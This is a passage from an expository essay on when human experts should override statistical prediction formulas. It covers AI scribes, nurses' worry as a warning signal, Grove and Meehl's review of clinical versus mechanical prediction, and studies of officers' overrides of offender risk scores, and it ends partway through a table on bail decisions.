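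Scribes also add facts about other people and give passing remarks too much weight. One man mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe included her leg pain in his note. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis.

Recording can even reduce what the doctor knows. Five of the 17 doctors said they remembered patients less well when the scribe wrote the notes. One said she used to get the whole picture of a previous visit from her own note within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's. If that is common, doctors will sometimes lose the side information that might have justified an override. Five interviews are thin evidence for this, and most of the doctors had used a scribe for less than six months.

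A recording can also contain information that nobody in the room put into words. *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm*, a protocol for a study of home health care, describes a plan to record three conversations between each patient and a nurse, then combine the recordings with health records to screen for early dementia. How a patient speaks may reveal something that no visit note mentions, though the protocol has no results yet.

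### Facts that people see or sense

Some of what people notice is hard to write down. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give examples from hospital wards. A nurse may notice that a patient looks paler as he needs slightly more oxygen, that his blood pressure takes longer to recover after she turns him in bed, or that another patient is a little less alert than yesterday. A systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 such signs and symptoms. Nurses often described being worried before vital signs changed. But the studies were retrospective, and a nurse may remember her worry differently once she knows the patient collapsed.

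Romero-Brufau and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the nurses' ratings, which were not part of the medical record, before anyone knew the outcome. On an average day, 0.15 per cent of patients deteriorated enough to need a transfer to intensive care. The figure was 2.6 per cent after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8 per cent after a rating of 4. The likelihood ratios, the factors by which these ratings multiplied the odds of a transfer, were 17.8 and 40.4.

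That is a strong signal, but it is far less decisive than a broken leg. About 94 per cent of the patients with the highest rating did not go to intensive care within a day. The nurse's worry was a good reason to examine the patient, but it was not enough to be sure of the outcome.

The ratings also predicted intensive care transfers very well overall, with an AUROC of 0.92. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was later transferred had a higher rating than one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that most published warning scores do worse, and conclude that the nurses must be using something beyond vital signs. The comparison is rough, because those results came from other patients in other hospitals. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so the figure does not measure what their private observations added.

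Another difficulty is that nurses act on their worry. When a rating rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other clinician in 98 per cent of cases, and that call may have led to the transfer that the rating seemed to predict. As another check, Romero-Brufau and colleagues had reviewers who did not know the ratings look at 492 suspected deteriorations. The reviewers confirmed 77 per cent. They confirmed 68 per cent for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent for the others, so the ability to recognise these signs seems to grow with practice.

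Worry is an awkward kind of fact by Meehl's standards because one nurse cannot inspect another's worry as they could an X-ray of a broken leg. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals often include worry in their warning systems, although its meaning is not always clear. In the Romero-Brufau study, the bedside nurse and a senior colleague agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a patient was deteriorating. Agreement can be high simply because most patients are not deteriorating, and even two nurses who always said "no" would agree every time.

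### Reading worry from the way nurses keep records

Sometimes the decisive fact is in the data but does not reach the person who needs it. Nurses write down some of their concerns, for example in the comments on a patient's chart, but according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely look at these comments. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way.

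Rossetti and colleagues built a model called CONCERN that estimates a patient's risk over the next 24 hours from signs of worry in how nurses keep records. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more. Doctors and nurses see the estimate as a green, yellow or red mark beside the patient's name.

In a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to show the mark or to carry on as usual. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55 per cent in the units with the mark and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, the researchers estimated the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6 per cent. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent. Staff may have been acting sooner on patients they would otherwise have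 left on the ward, but the trial cannot show how many of those transfers were necessary.

The trial tested a package that included a display the whole team could see, so it does not show how much the record-keeping patterns add to a forecast. Wan and colleagues measured this directly, using records from 63,285 intensive care patients in 208 American hospitals. Patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest averaged 37.5 heart-rate readings, compared with 24.7 for the rest. Wan and colleagues then predicted these events 12 hours ahead from the MEWS, from how often nurses recorded observations, and from both together.

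| Information in the model | Share of events it caught | Share of its alarms that were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS only | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Frequency of observations only | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

How often nurses took readings predicted the events about as well as the readings themselves did. Combining the two more than doubled the share of correct alarms compared with the MEWS alone, though some of that gain may have come from the method, because the combined model learned its weights from the data while the MEWS used fixed points. The combined model still missed 72 per cent of the events.

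The model's data also leave out what worried the nurse. They include the extra readings, but a nurse may take those because a doctor ordered them or the ward's routine requires them. Extra readings would become a weaker signal if a hospital changed its rules on how often to check patients. A nurse who has just noticed something alarming but has not yet charted it has information the model lacks.

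### Facts that arrive too late

A fact can enter the record too late for the model to use it. The veterans' clinics give clinicians 24 hours to finish a note, so a model that runs on the evening of a visit may lack what the patient said that morning. One doctor in the Toronto study wondered whether to correct the scribe's notes between patients or at the end of the day, and whether she would still remember the corrections by then.

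Researchers sometimes leave out the most recent data on purpose. Wan and colleagues used nothing from the last 12 hours before a death, cardiac arrest or discharge, because a warning is more useful when staff have time to respond. If a patient is stable until six hours before a cardiac arrest, the decisive signs all fall in the excluded period.

CONCERN updates its estimate every hour, which shortens the delay considerably. But it displays nothing for the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, so during that time the staff have only their own observations and any other warning systems the hospital has. Frequent updates also help only with facts that the model uses as features. If nobody had reported the closure to the service that supplies the navigation app, refreshing the app every minute would not help the driver.

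In 1993, Dawes and colleagues added that some influences on an outcome, such as genetic dispositions, could not yet be measured but might be later. Such a fact gives neither the person nor the model an advantage until somebody develops a test for it.

### Facts that privacy, law or cost keep out

Patients sometimes ask doctors to turn the scribe off. Huang and colleagues heard about one man with a very sensitive problem who refused to be recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. Some doctors anticipate this and do not mention the scribe when they expect a difficult appointment. A collection of recorded consultations will therefore have too few conversations about the subjects that patients find hardest to discuss, and a model trained on it will be weakest on those subjects.

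Other studies found less of a problem. In *Patients Can Administer Mobile Audio Recordings to Increase Knowledge*, men with advanced prostate cancer recorded their own appointments, and clinicians reported no interference in 46 of 48 cases, though one said that recording led to a "loss of frank exchange". In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, most clinicians said recording made little difference to the conversation, but some thought patients might avoid sensitive topics. All these patients had agreed to be recorded, and patients who would have held back the most may have refused.

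Privacy measures can also remove facts that were recorded. Wan and colleagues used intensive care records in which all dates and times had been replaced with the number of minutes since admission to protect patients' identities. They therefore could not use the time of day or the day of the week, which CONCERN does use. The loss was probably small, since they report that the CONCERN team had tested time-of-day information and found no significant improvement.

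The law may forbid the use of a fact even when everyone involved knows it. For example, an American lender may not count an applicant's religion against her. Unlike the other causes, this rule binds the person as well as the model, so a loan officer who has this side information may not use it to override a formula.

A more ordinary obstacle is the time it takes to record information. One Toronto doctor needed two to five minutes to explain the scribe to a new patient, in appointments of 10 to 15 minutes. The nurses in the Romero-Brufau study had to fill in a separate paper form for every patient on every shift. They returned 93 per cent of the forms, but they had helped to design the rating and knew that researchers were waiting for the results. Nurses on a busy ward might not keep this up for years.

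Grove and Meehl thought that clinicians exaggerated such costs, because clinics collect facts about patients anyway and a supervised clerk could count which predictions came true. That is a fair answer for facts that someone already writes down, but it does not help with a fact that takes an extra ten minutes of conversation to discover.

### Having the fact and knowing what it implies

The equation for predicting Professor X's cinema visits had no information about the professor's leg. It also had no weight for broken legs, so entering the doctor's report in a new column would not have changed the forecast.

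A large language model, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of text, some of it about fractures and what people can do while they recover. Given the doctor's report, it would very probably forecast that the professor will stay at home, even without any records of cinema-goers with broken legs. It would have no reason to make that forecast if it didn't have the report.

| | The fact about this case | What such a fact implies |
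|---|---|---|
| Cinema equation | missing | missing |
| Cinema equation with a new column | present | missing |
| Language model without the doctor's report | missing | probably present |
| Language model with the doctor's report | present | probably present |
| Sociologist | present | present |

Huang and colleagues describe a real case of the third row. A woman with metastatic cancer saw her doctor about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both of them knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it did not appear in the AI scribe's note. The language model behind the scribe had almost certainly learned from texts that connect cancer with weight loss, but that general knowledge didn't help because the cancer never came up in the conversation.

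A language model can also have the fact but give it the wrong weight, as in the heartburn case. The word "probably" in the table allows for such mistakes. They are more likely with a fact whose effect depends on the circumstances than with one whose effect is obvious, such as a hip cast.

Models that read text and images reduce the need for someone to turn a fact into a number. A model with access to the full chart could use a nurse's comment that nobody had coded, and a model that analyses photographs could in principle detect that a patient looked pale. But these models are limited to what someone wrote down or photographed. Even a model that read the veterans' notes perfectly would have missed much of what the patients had said, and a radiology model that receives only the scan has no access to the patient's history.

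### Asking for what is missing

A human scribe can interrupt to ask what the doctor meant, but the ambient scribes in the Toronto study only listened. One doctor found that typing her own notes had helped her notice gaps. If a note on a feverish patient looked too short, she would realise she had forgotten a group of questions. When the ambient scribe wrote the note, she lost that reminder and might not discover the gap until the patient had left.

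Software can also ask patients questions. *Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods* describes a prototype for cancer outpatients that combined wearable sensors, patients' reports of their symptoms, and data from their health records. The patients' reports and the health records were the best predictors of trouble over the following seven days. Only 50 patients took part, so the study shows little more than that asking is feasible and perhaps useful.

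A fixed questionnaire brings back the problem of rare facts, since nobody can write a question for each of 100 unlikely events. An open question might cover many of them. If someone had asked Professor X whether anything had happened that might keep him at home, he would surely have mentioned his leg. A conventional formula could not use his answer, but a language model could, because it does not need a separate column for each possible reply.

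Asking questions works when the person knows that the fact matters. Iakovlev and Liang argued that a conversation that brings out a few facts of unknown importance is unlikely to beat a model with a long list of inputs. Questions also help little when a nurse feels uneasy about a patient and cannot say why, or when a patient does not want to answer.

### After someone records the fact

A formula may predict better from a person's observations than that person does. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and also the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine separate ratings did modestly better. The pathologists had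 seen something useful in the slides, but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

The APACHE scores seem to follow the same course, since APACHE-II did worse than a doctor and APACHE-III later did better than doctors. But the evidence does not show that the new version included what the doctor had noticed at the bedside. Dawes and colleagues mention the later result only in a footnote, added after they had finished their chapter. The result comes from a separate publication, so it was not a second test against the same doctor. APACHE-III may have done better because of added facts, better weights or a different comparison.

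Wan and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that recorded observations can improve a forecast, because all their models used data from the same group of patients. They did not test whether the improved model could make better forecasts than the nurses.

Adding a fact also requires enough cases with known outcomes to estimate its weight, and a single hospital may have only a few. Dawes and colleagues recommend using data from elsewhere as well. In a 1980 study, Rubin used students' earlier grades and admission test scores to predict how they would perform at 82 American law schools. He calculated weights for each school, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. On new data, these adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. A hospital that had just begun to record nurses' worry could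 do the same with figures from other hospitals. Some outcomes may be unknown, however, as when a parole board never learns how the prisoners it refused would have behaved.

It is not always clear whether a new entry in the data is a fact or a forecast. A nurse who scores a patient as getting worse has already combined everything she has noticed into one judgment. Dawes and colleagues see no sharp distinction between facts and forecasts, because almost every input to a formula involves some human interpretation. They would add the nurse's judgment to the formula and test whether, and how much, it improves the predictions.

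Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, argue that clinicians supply information that tables of past frequencies cannot capture. In their first study, formulas built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against formulas fitted to data. In their second study, people who made one overall prediction were less accurate than a fixed rule that combined their smaller judgments.

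## The comparative studies and the argument against frequent overrides

Few researchers have recorded why clinicians override formulas, but many have compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas on the same cases. Grove and Meehl collected these comparisons and used them to argue that clinicians who think they have found a broken-leg case are usually wrong.

### Choosing the 136 studies

Grove and Meehl looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health matter such as a diagnosis. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical rule. They found 136 such studies, with 617 comparisons. The "clinicians" included medical specialists, parole boards and admissions committees, and some had no experience of the task. The rules ranged from a cut-off on a single variable to the artificial intelligence programs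 of the time.

They left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula made predictions about different people, because one group might have been easier to predict. They also left out comparisons in which the clinicians could skip the hardest cases and the formula could not. In Burgess's parole study, for example, the psychiatrists left many men undecided, while his count of favourable facts gave a forecast for everyone. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that two of the psychiatrists were right for 85 and 80 per cent of the men they expected to succeed on parole, and for 30 and 51 per cent of those they expected to fail. The count was right for 86 per cent of the men it expected to succeed and 51 per cent of those it expected to fail. Grove and Meehl describe the psychiatrists as slightly better than the count at predicting success, but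 in these figures both were less accurate than the count.

The clinician in each study also had to have at least all the facts that the formula used. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had extra facts, so any unfairness favoured the clinician.

Some studies reported the percentage of correct predictions and others reported correlations, so Grove and Meehl converted both to a common scale. They took the median difference in each study and counted one method as clearly better if that difference was at least .1 on the scale. This is roughly the difference between 50 and 60 per cent correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. Smaller differences in percentage are enough near the top, such as 90 per cent against 96. Recht describes the threshold as about five percentage points, which is right only for very high or very low hit rates.

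The formula clearly won in 64 studies, the clinician clearly won in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. If the two methods were equally accurate and the studies were independent, clinicians should have won about half of the 72 clear results, and the probability of their winning eight or fewer would be less than one in a billion. A later review by Ægisdóttir and others, which Recht cites, had similar results, with statistical methods better in 52 per cent of 48 predictions and clinicians better in 10 per cent.

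Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify areas where clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Experience and professional training made almost no difference.

Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But in 1996 a computer-generated report on one personality test cost about $30, and most clinicians Grove and Meehl had observed could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes. At their assumed wage of $30 an hour, the clinician cost less.

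### When the clinician knew more

In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with an equation that used only a college aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus an interviewer's notes, the results of interest, personality and further aptitude tests, and an eight-page form that asked about things like hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves.

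The counsellors and the equation were about equally accurate for women, but for men the equation accounted for 8 per cent more of the variation in grades. The counsellors were well placed to hear about any broken-leg cases among these students. Either they rarely heard of any, or their other judgments reduced their accuracy more than this information improved it.

The Pennsylvania parole interviewers also had more facts than the formula. Dawes and colleagues describe 743 final decisions by the parole board from 1977 and 1978. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one, and granted parole in 84.7 per cent. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by committing a crime, absconding or breaking a condition of their parole. The interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to who failed.

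The interviewers did better at predicting how serious any new crime would be. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the interviewers' ratings of how likely each man was to commit assault correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime. But past heroin use, recorded only as yes or no, correlated .45 with it.

Dawes and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this study, which is that nobody could observe how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this problem "selective labels". It arises when records contain outcomes only for cases that were decided a certain way. The interviewers may have been good at identifying the highest-risk prisoners and keeping them in prison, in which case the follow-up would miss their best predictions.

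People who act on a prediction can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. In a 1983 study of violence on a psychiatric ward, staff may have taken precautions with the patients they expected to be violent, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Dawes and colleagues reply that critics need a new explanation for each study and have no data to support any of them. This dismisses the critics too quickly on the parole study, where the missing outcomes are a real problem. But neither explanation works for Sarbin's counsellors. They interviewed students who were about to start classes anyway, and a private forecast would not have changed a student's grades much.

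Extra information can even make judgments worse. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout describe what they call the interview effect: people such as admissions officers judge candidates worse from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone. They must be giving too much weight to something they heard or saw in the interview. This is true on average, and an occasional interview may still reveal a fact that should change the decision.

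### The argument in a thousand cases

Grove and Meehl argue from total accuracy to the quality of overrides. They do it in words, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases. They agree on 800, and both are right in 590 of those. They disagree on the other 200. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. The formula is right in 110 and the clinician in 90, so the totals are

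formula: 590 + 110 = 700
clinician: 590 + 90 = 680.

The 800 agreed cases add the same number to both totals, so any difference comes from the 200 disagreements. If the clinician were right in more than half of those, they would have the higher total. In the comparative studies, the clinician hardly ever does. Grove and Meehl conclude that when clinicians override a formula because of a supposed broken leg, they tend to be wrong.

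The arithmetic is sound, but the review's scoring is too coarse to support the conclusion for every study. Grove and Meehl would have counted totals of 700 and 680 as a tie. They would also have counted a tie if the clinician had won 145 of the 200 disagreements, because the totals would then be 735 and 645, a difference just under their threshold. The 64 ties are therefore weak evidence of who was right when the clinician and the formula disagreed. The 64 studies in which the formula clearly won are better evidence, because the clinicians in those studies must have lost most of the disagreements.

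### Disagreements that have nothing to do with broken legs

A total of 680 also does not show why the clinician disagreed with the formula in any of the 200 cases, as Grove and Meehl point out. They suspect that in most disagreements the clinician has noticed nothing special and has only weighted the same facts less well, or less consistently, than the formula.

A 1970 study by Goldberg shows how much inconsistency can matter. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, using only their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers, without using the true diagnoses. The equations were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Bishop and Trout say this was true for 26 of the 29 clinicians, while Grove and Meehl say it was true for all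 of them. Each equation was based only on the test scores and the clinician's own answers, but it weighted the scores the same way every time.

Dawes and colleagues describe a related method, lens model analysis. It divides a person's judgments into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, and a steady remainder that may reflect intuition or a sense of how facts combine. Only the weighted sum is related to the true outcomes. This is strong evidence against overrides based on a different reading of the same facts. It is much weaker evidence against an override in Professor X's case, because researchers can analyse only the facts they have coded, and his broken leg was not one of them.

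Good broken-leg overrides could therefore be hidden among many poor disagreements. Suppose 20 of the 200 disagreements are deliberate broken-leg overrides, and the clinician is right in 16 of them. In the other 180, the clinician is right 74 times and the formula 106 times. The clinician's total is still 680, but different policies give quite different results.

| Policy | 800 agreed cases | 20 broken-leg overrides | 180 other disagreements | Total right |
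|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the formula | 590 | 4 | 106 | 700 |
| Always follow the clinician | 590 | 16 | 74 | 680 |
| Follow the formula except in the 20 | 590 | 16 | 106 | 712 |
| Follow the clinician except in the 20 | 590 | 4 | 74 | 668 |

Allowing only the deliberate overrides gives the best result, 712. Forbidding them and changing nothing else gives the worst, 668, because the clinician makes the other 180 judgments as before. This could happen in a hospital that told its staff to stop making exceptions but still let them predict in their heads.

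This possibility weakens Grove and Meehl's own conclusion. The comparative studies show that clinicians do badly overall when they disagree with formulas, but they could still be very accurate in a small subset of those cases. Grove and Meehl thought that if research confirmed this, clinicians should learn to follow the formula in general and depart from it only in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

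### Judges who had the rule in front of them

A clinician in a comparative study may never see the formula's answer, so a clinician who disagrees with the formula has not always chosen to override it. Dawes and colleagues found a few studies in which people knew the rule and were free to improve on it.

In a study Goldberg published in 1968, experts received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in MMPI profiles. Even with the rule, their judgments were less accurate than the rule alone, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. In an earlier Goldberg study, judges learned immediately whether they were right on each of 861 trials, but they still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four scores equal weight.

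Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) designed a similar test about baseball. People judged which players had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961. The researchers told them, correctly, that among candidates who were not pitchers, the one whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70 per cent of the time. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The experts did worse than the others and reported using the rule less often.

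The baseball study is closer to the broken-leg case than Goldberg's, because an expert might remember who had won. That fact is certain, decisive and outside the rule, so anyone who remembered it should have ignored the standings. The experts were more likely to have such memories, yet they scored lower. They probably also departed from the rule when they only had an opinion about which player was better, and those departures lowered their scores more than their memories raised them.

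Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tested this arrangement in only a few contexts. The experts in Goldberg's study also had no chance to find a broken leg, because they were judging test profiles and could not talk to the patients.

### How often a suspected exception must be real

A clinician who suspects an exception cannot yet know whether it is real, but we can work out how often such suspicions must be correct for overrides to do more good than harm.

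Suppose a formula gives a patient a .75 probability of completing a course of treatment, and the clinician thinks that something makes this patient different. Let r be the proportion of such suspicions that turn out to be real exceptions. Suppose that real exceptions complete the treatment only 10 per cent of the time, and that the rest do so 75 per cent of the time, like anyone else with that score. Among all the patients the clinician flags, the proportion who complete it is

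0.10r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.75 − 0.65r.

Predicting that these patients will drop out pays only if fewer than half of them complete the treatment. That requires

r > 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.385.

More than 38 per cent of the suspected exceptions must therefore be real. In general, the share that are real, r, must be greater than (s − 0.5)/(s − q), where s is the formula's score and q is its success rate among real exceptions.

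| Formula's score | Real exceptions succeed 1% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| .75 | 34% | 38% | 56% |
| .90 | 45% | 50% | 67% |

A suspicion must be more reliable to justify an override when the formula is more confident or the exception is less decisive. Professor X's case requires a reliability of about 45 per cent if his score is .90, as in the 1957 paper, or about 41 per cent if it is .84, as in Grove and Meehl's version. The doctor's report easily meets either requirement because it is almost certainly true. For Jones, the therapy patient with the supposed mother-figure problem, the earlier example assumed that half of the patients with the problem still have the predicted outcome. Under that assumption, even certainty that he has the problem would not justify predicting the opposite.

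At the 38 per cent threshold, a clinician can be wrong about most suspected exceptions and still come out ahead, but the gain is very small near that point. If the clinician flags 100 patients and 40 are real exceptions, 36 of the 40 will drop out, and so will 15 of the other 60. The clinician is right about 51 patients, 15 of them by luck, and has replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one for the other 49. Grove and Meehl think clinicians notice the mistakes they could have prevented and forget the ones that the same policy would cause. They quote the Victorian economist Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". A clinician who remembers only the 51 successes will have a very high opinion of these overrides.

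The standard is harder to meet when exceptions are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients with a score of .75 are real exceptions and the clinician spots 18 of them. To meet the standard, she can mistakenly flag at most 28 of the other 980, or fewer than 3 per cent. If she sees something special in one ordinary patient in ten, she will flag 98 of them as well as the 18 real exceptions. About 41 of her 116 overrides will then be right and 75 will be wrong.

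All these figures hold only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a parole board thinks that releasing someone who then fails is three times as bad as holding someone who would have succeeded. It should release a prisoner only if his probability of success is above .75. For a man whose score is just above that, a slight doubt is enough to change the decision. If the board instead thinks a needless refusal is three times as bad as a failed release, it should release anyone with a probability above .25. With the same 10 per cent success rate among real exceptions, about 77 per cent of its suspicions about men with a score of .75 would then have to be correct to justify holding them.

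### Whether the comparison was fair

Clinicians often complain that the studies restricted them to facts that fit into a formula. But clinicians had extra information in most of the review's 136 studies, which answers much of this complaint. Formulas can also use clinicians' impressions, as Wittman's electroshock scale did. Bishop and Trout give another example, a 1946 rule that used clinicians' ratings of how well psychiatric patients understood their own condition to predict how long they would stay in hospital.

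Grove and Meehl give the results of Wittman's scale by category. Combined, these come to about 81 per cent correct, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff. The staff's figure may even be too high, because the staff also helped judge how the patients had done.

Dawes and colleagues pointed out about the APACHE-II study that a clinician who has extra facts and predicts better than a model may do so because of those facts. Grove and Meehl explain the eight exceptions in their review partly in this way and partly by chance. This is a good reason not to conclude that those clinicians were better at combining facts, but the results still matter to a discussion of broken legs, because defenders of overrides say that clinicians can do better than a model by knowing something it does not.

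It is also uncertain whether such wins are more common in medicine. Dawes and colleagues say that exceptions come up particularly there, and mention a 1989 study in which doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula. Grove and Meehl did not find that their eight exceptions were concentrated among doctors. With so few cases, both findings could easily be due to chance.

Recht accepts that statistical rules win these comparisons, but thinks the terms of the comparison almost guarantee it. Meehl considered only questions with a small set of possible answers, gave the people and the rules the same machine-readable facts, and judged both by their average success. Recht calls this a rigged game and offers a short proof to support the claim.

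The proof groups people who have the same features, and the rules of the game require the same forecast for everyone in a group. The average score depends only on that forecast and on the proportion of the group for whom the event happens. If the score is squared error, the best forecast is that proportion. Other scoring methods may have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on the group's rate. Nobody knows the rates beforehand, so the obvious method is to estimate them from past cases, which is what a statistical rule does. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of how to measure success determines the best way to predict.

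This explains well why formulas win when both sides have the same facts, but it does not cover a person with extra information. The sociologist who has heard about the broken leg puts Professor X in a different group from other people with the same features, and gets a better average score by doing so. In the thousand-case example, the policy with 20 overrides had the highest average. Sarbin's counsellors could also have beaten the equation under the same scoring if they had used their extra facts well. Their failure was therefore a finding about people rather than a guaranteed result of the measure chosen.

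Recht is more persuasive about what the comparisons leave out. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which have no short list of answers to score. Doctors and judges also consider benefits that an accuracy score does not count. A parole board might release a dying prisoner on compassionate grounds, against what the formula seems to recommend, while still accepting the formula's estimate that he could reoffend.

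A formula can also become outdated. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their models, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking formulas periodically, and reply that a changing world will mislead clinicians too. But an outdated formula changes the break-even calculation. If patients with a score of .75 now complete treatment only 60 per cent of the time, overrides break even when 20 per cent of the clinician's suspicions are correct, instead of 38 per cent. If the true rate has fallen below 50 per cent, predicting that these patients will drop out is right more often than not even when none of them is a real exception, and the clinic needs a new formula.

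## What records of real overrides show

In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no studies of deliberate broken-leg overrides. Such a study needs records that distinguish a decision to overrule a formula from an ordinary difference of opinion, and that show what happened afterwards. Prisons, courts, child-welfare agencies and companies have since adopted prediction tools that leave a recommendation on file next to the person's final decision, but reliable information about outcomes has been harder to get.

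### Officers who change an offender's risk category

In Quebec, corrections officers have assessed offenders with a questionnaire called the Level of Service and Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). It has 43 scored items on topics such as criminal history, work and drug use. The total puts the offender in one of five risk categories, from very low (0 to 4 points) to very high (30 or more). In a separate section of the form, the officer can move the offender to another category because of something the score misses, so a reader can tell a deliberate override from a mistake in adding up the points.

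In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2021) examined the forms of 15,744 people sentenced in Quebec between 2008 and 2011. Officers changed the risk category of 650 of them, or 4.1 per cent, close to the roughly 5 per cent that the questionnaire's designers recommend. In 76.5 per cent of these cases, they raised the risk. The user guide may encourage this, because it lets officers raise the risk by any number of categories but lower it by only one.

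The overrides were concentrated in a small group of offenders with low scores.

| Offenders in Quebec | Share whose category the officer changed |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1% |
| Score of 10 or less | 12.6% |
| Score of 10 or less, convicted of a violent or sexual offence | 29.8% |
| The same, and the officer noted an intimidating or controlling personality | 54.1% |

These overrides do not look much like broken-leg cases. A third of the sample had been convicted of a violent or sexual offence, so such convictions are common and a formula could include them. Frechette and Lussier could also use the information on file to predict fairly well which offenders had received an override (AUROC 0.77). Some of that information was officers' impressions, but overrides based on one-off facts about individuals should have been harder to predict.

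Most of the changes were also small. Only 63 of the 650 offenders moved by more than one category. Earlier studies had found that officers often override scores close to a boundary, where one point separates low risk from moderate risk. The doctor's report about Professor X, by contrast, lowered his probability of going to the cinema from .90 to almost zero.

Frechette and Lussier did not test whether the overrides improved predictions of reoffending, but others have. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision*, studied a related questionnaire in Ontario. Officers overrode 15.4 per cent of scores, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the assessed risk. The adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones. Parent and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Overrides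 With the YLS/CMI*, a paper on young offenders, cite the same finding from earlier work, including Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018).

Most of the earlier studies that Frechette and Lussier review found that overrides did not improve predictions. In one study of 38,689 offenders, the questionnaire had an AUROC of 0.740 and the override 0.456, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). Another study found that overrides improved the predictions, but it included only 19 of them.

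A figure below 0.5 suggests that the officers were raising the risk ratings of people who were less likely than others to reoffend. The officers could still have been right that these people were riskier than their scores suggested. Suppose that 10 per cent of low-risk offenders and 30 per cent of moderate-risk offenders reoffend, and that an officer picks out a group of low-risk offenders who will reoffend at a rate of 18 per cent. They are riskier than their scores suggest but still less risky than most offenders. Moving them to the moderate category corrects the forecast by too much and makes it worse, because it is now 12 points too high instead of 8 points too low.

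An override can also change the outcome. Frechette and Lussier cite a study in which offenders whose risk rating had been raised saw their probation officers more often and received more intensive treatment. If the extra supervision lowers the group's reoffending rate from 18 per cent to the 10 per cent that the original score predicted, the score will look exactly right in the records and the officer will look wrong.

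Frechette and Lussier suspect that many officers are not trying to correct the forecast. An officer may agree that a man convicted of a sexual offence is unlikely to reoffend, but still want him watched closely because a new offence would be so serious. If so, it would be unfair to judge the override by how well it predicts reoffending of any kind. Alternatively, the officers may have given too much weight to a frightening but unlikely event. The data did not include the officers' reasons, so Frechette and Lussier could not tell which explanation was right.

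### What happens when half the outcomes are missing

Bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial, have the same selective labels problem as the Pennsylvania parole decisions. The court learns whether released defendants return to court and whether the police arrest them again, but not what detained defendants would have done if released.

Suppose a formula recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss a court date or be rearrested if released. A judge overrides the formula and detains 20 of the 100. The table shows what happens with three different judges.

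| Judge's overrides | Detained defendants who would have got into trouble | Trouble among the 80 released | Trouble if all 100 had gone home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20% |
| No better than chance | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20% |
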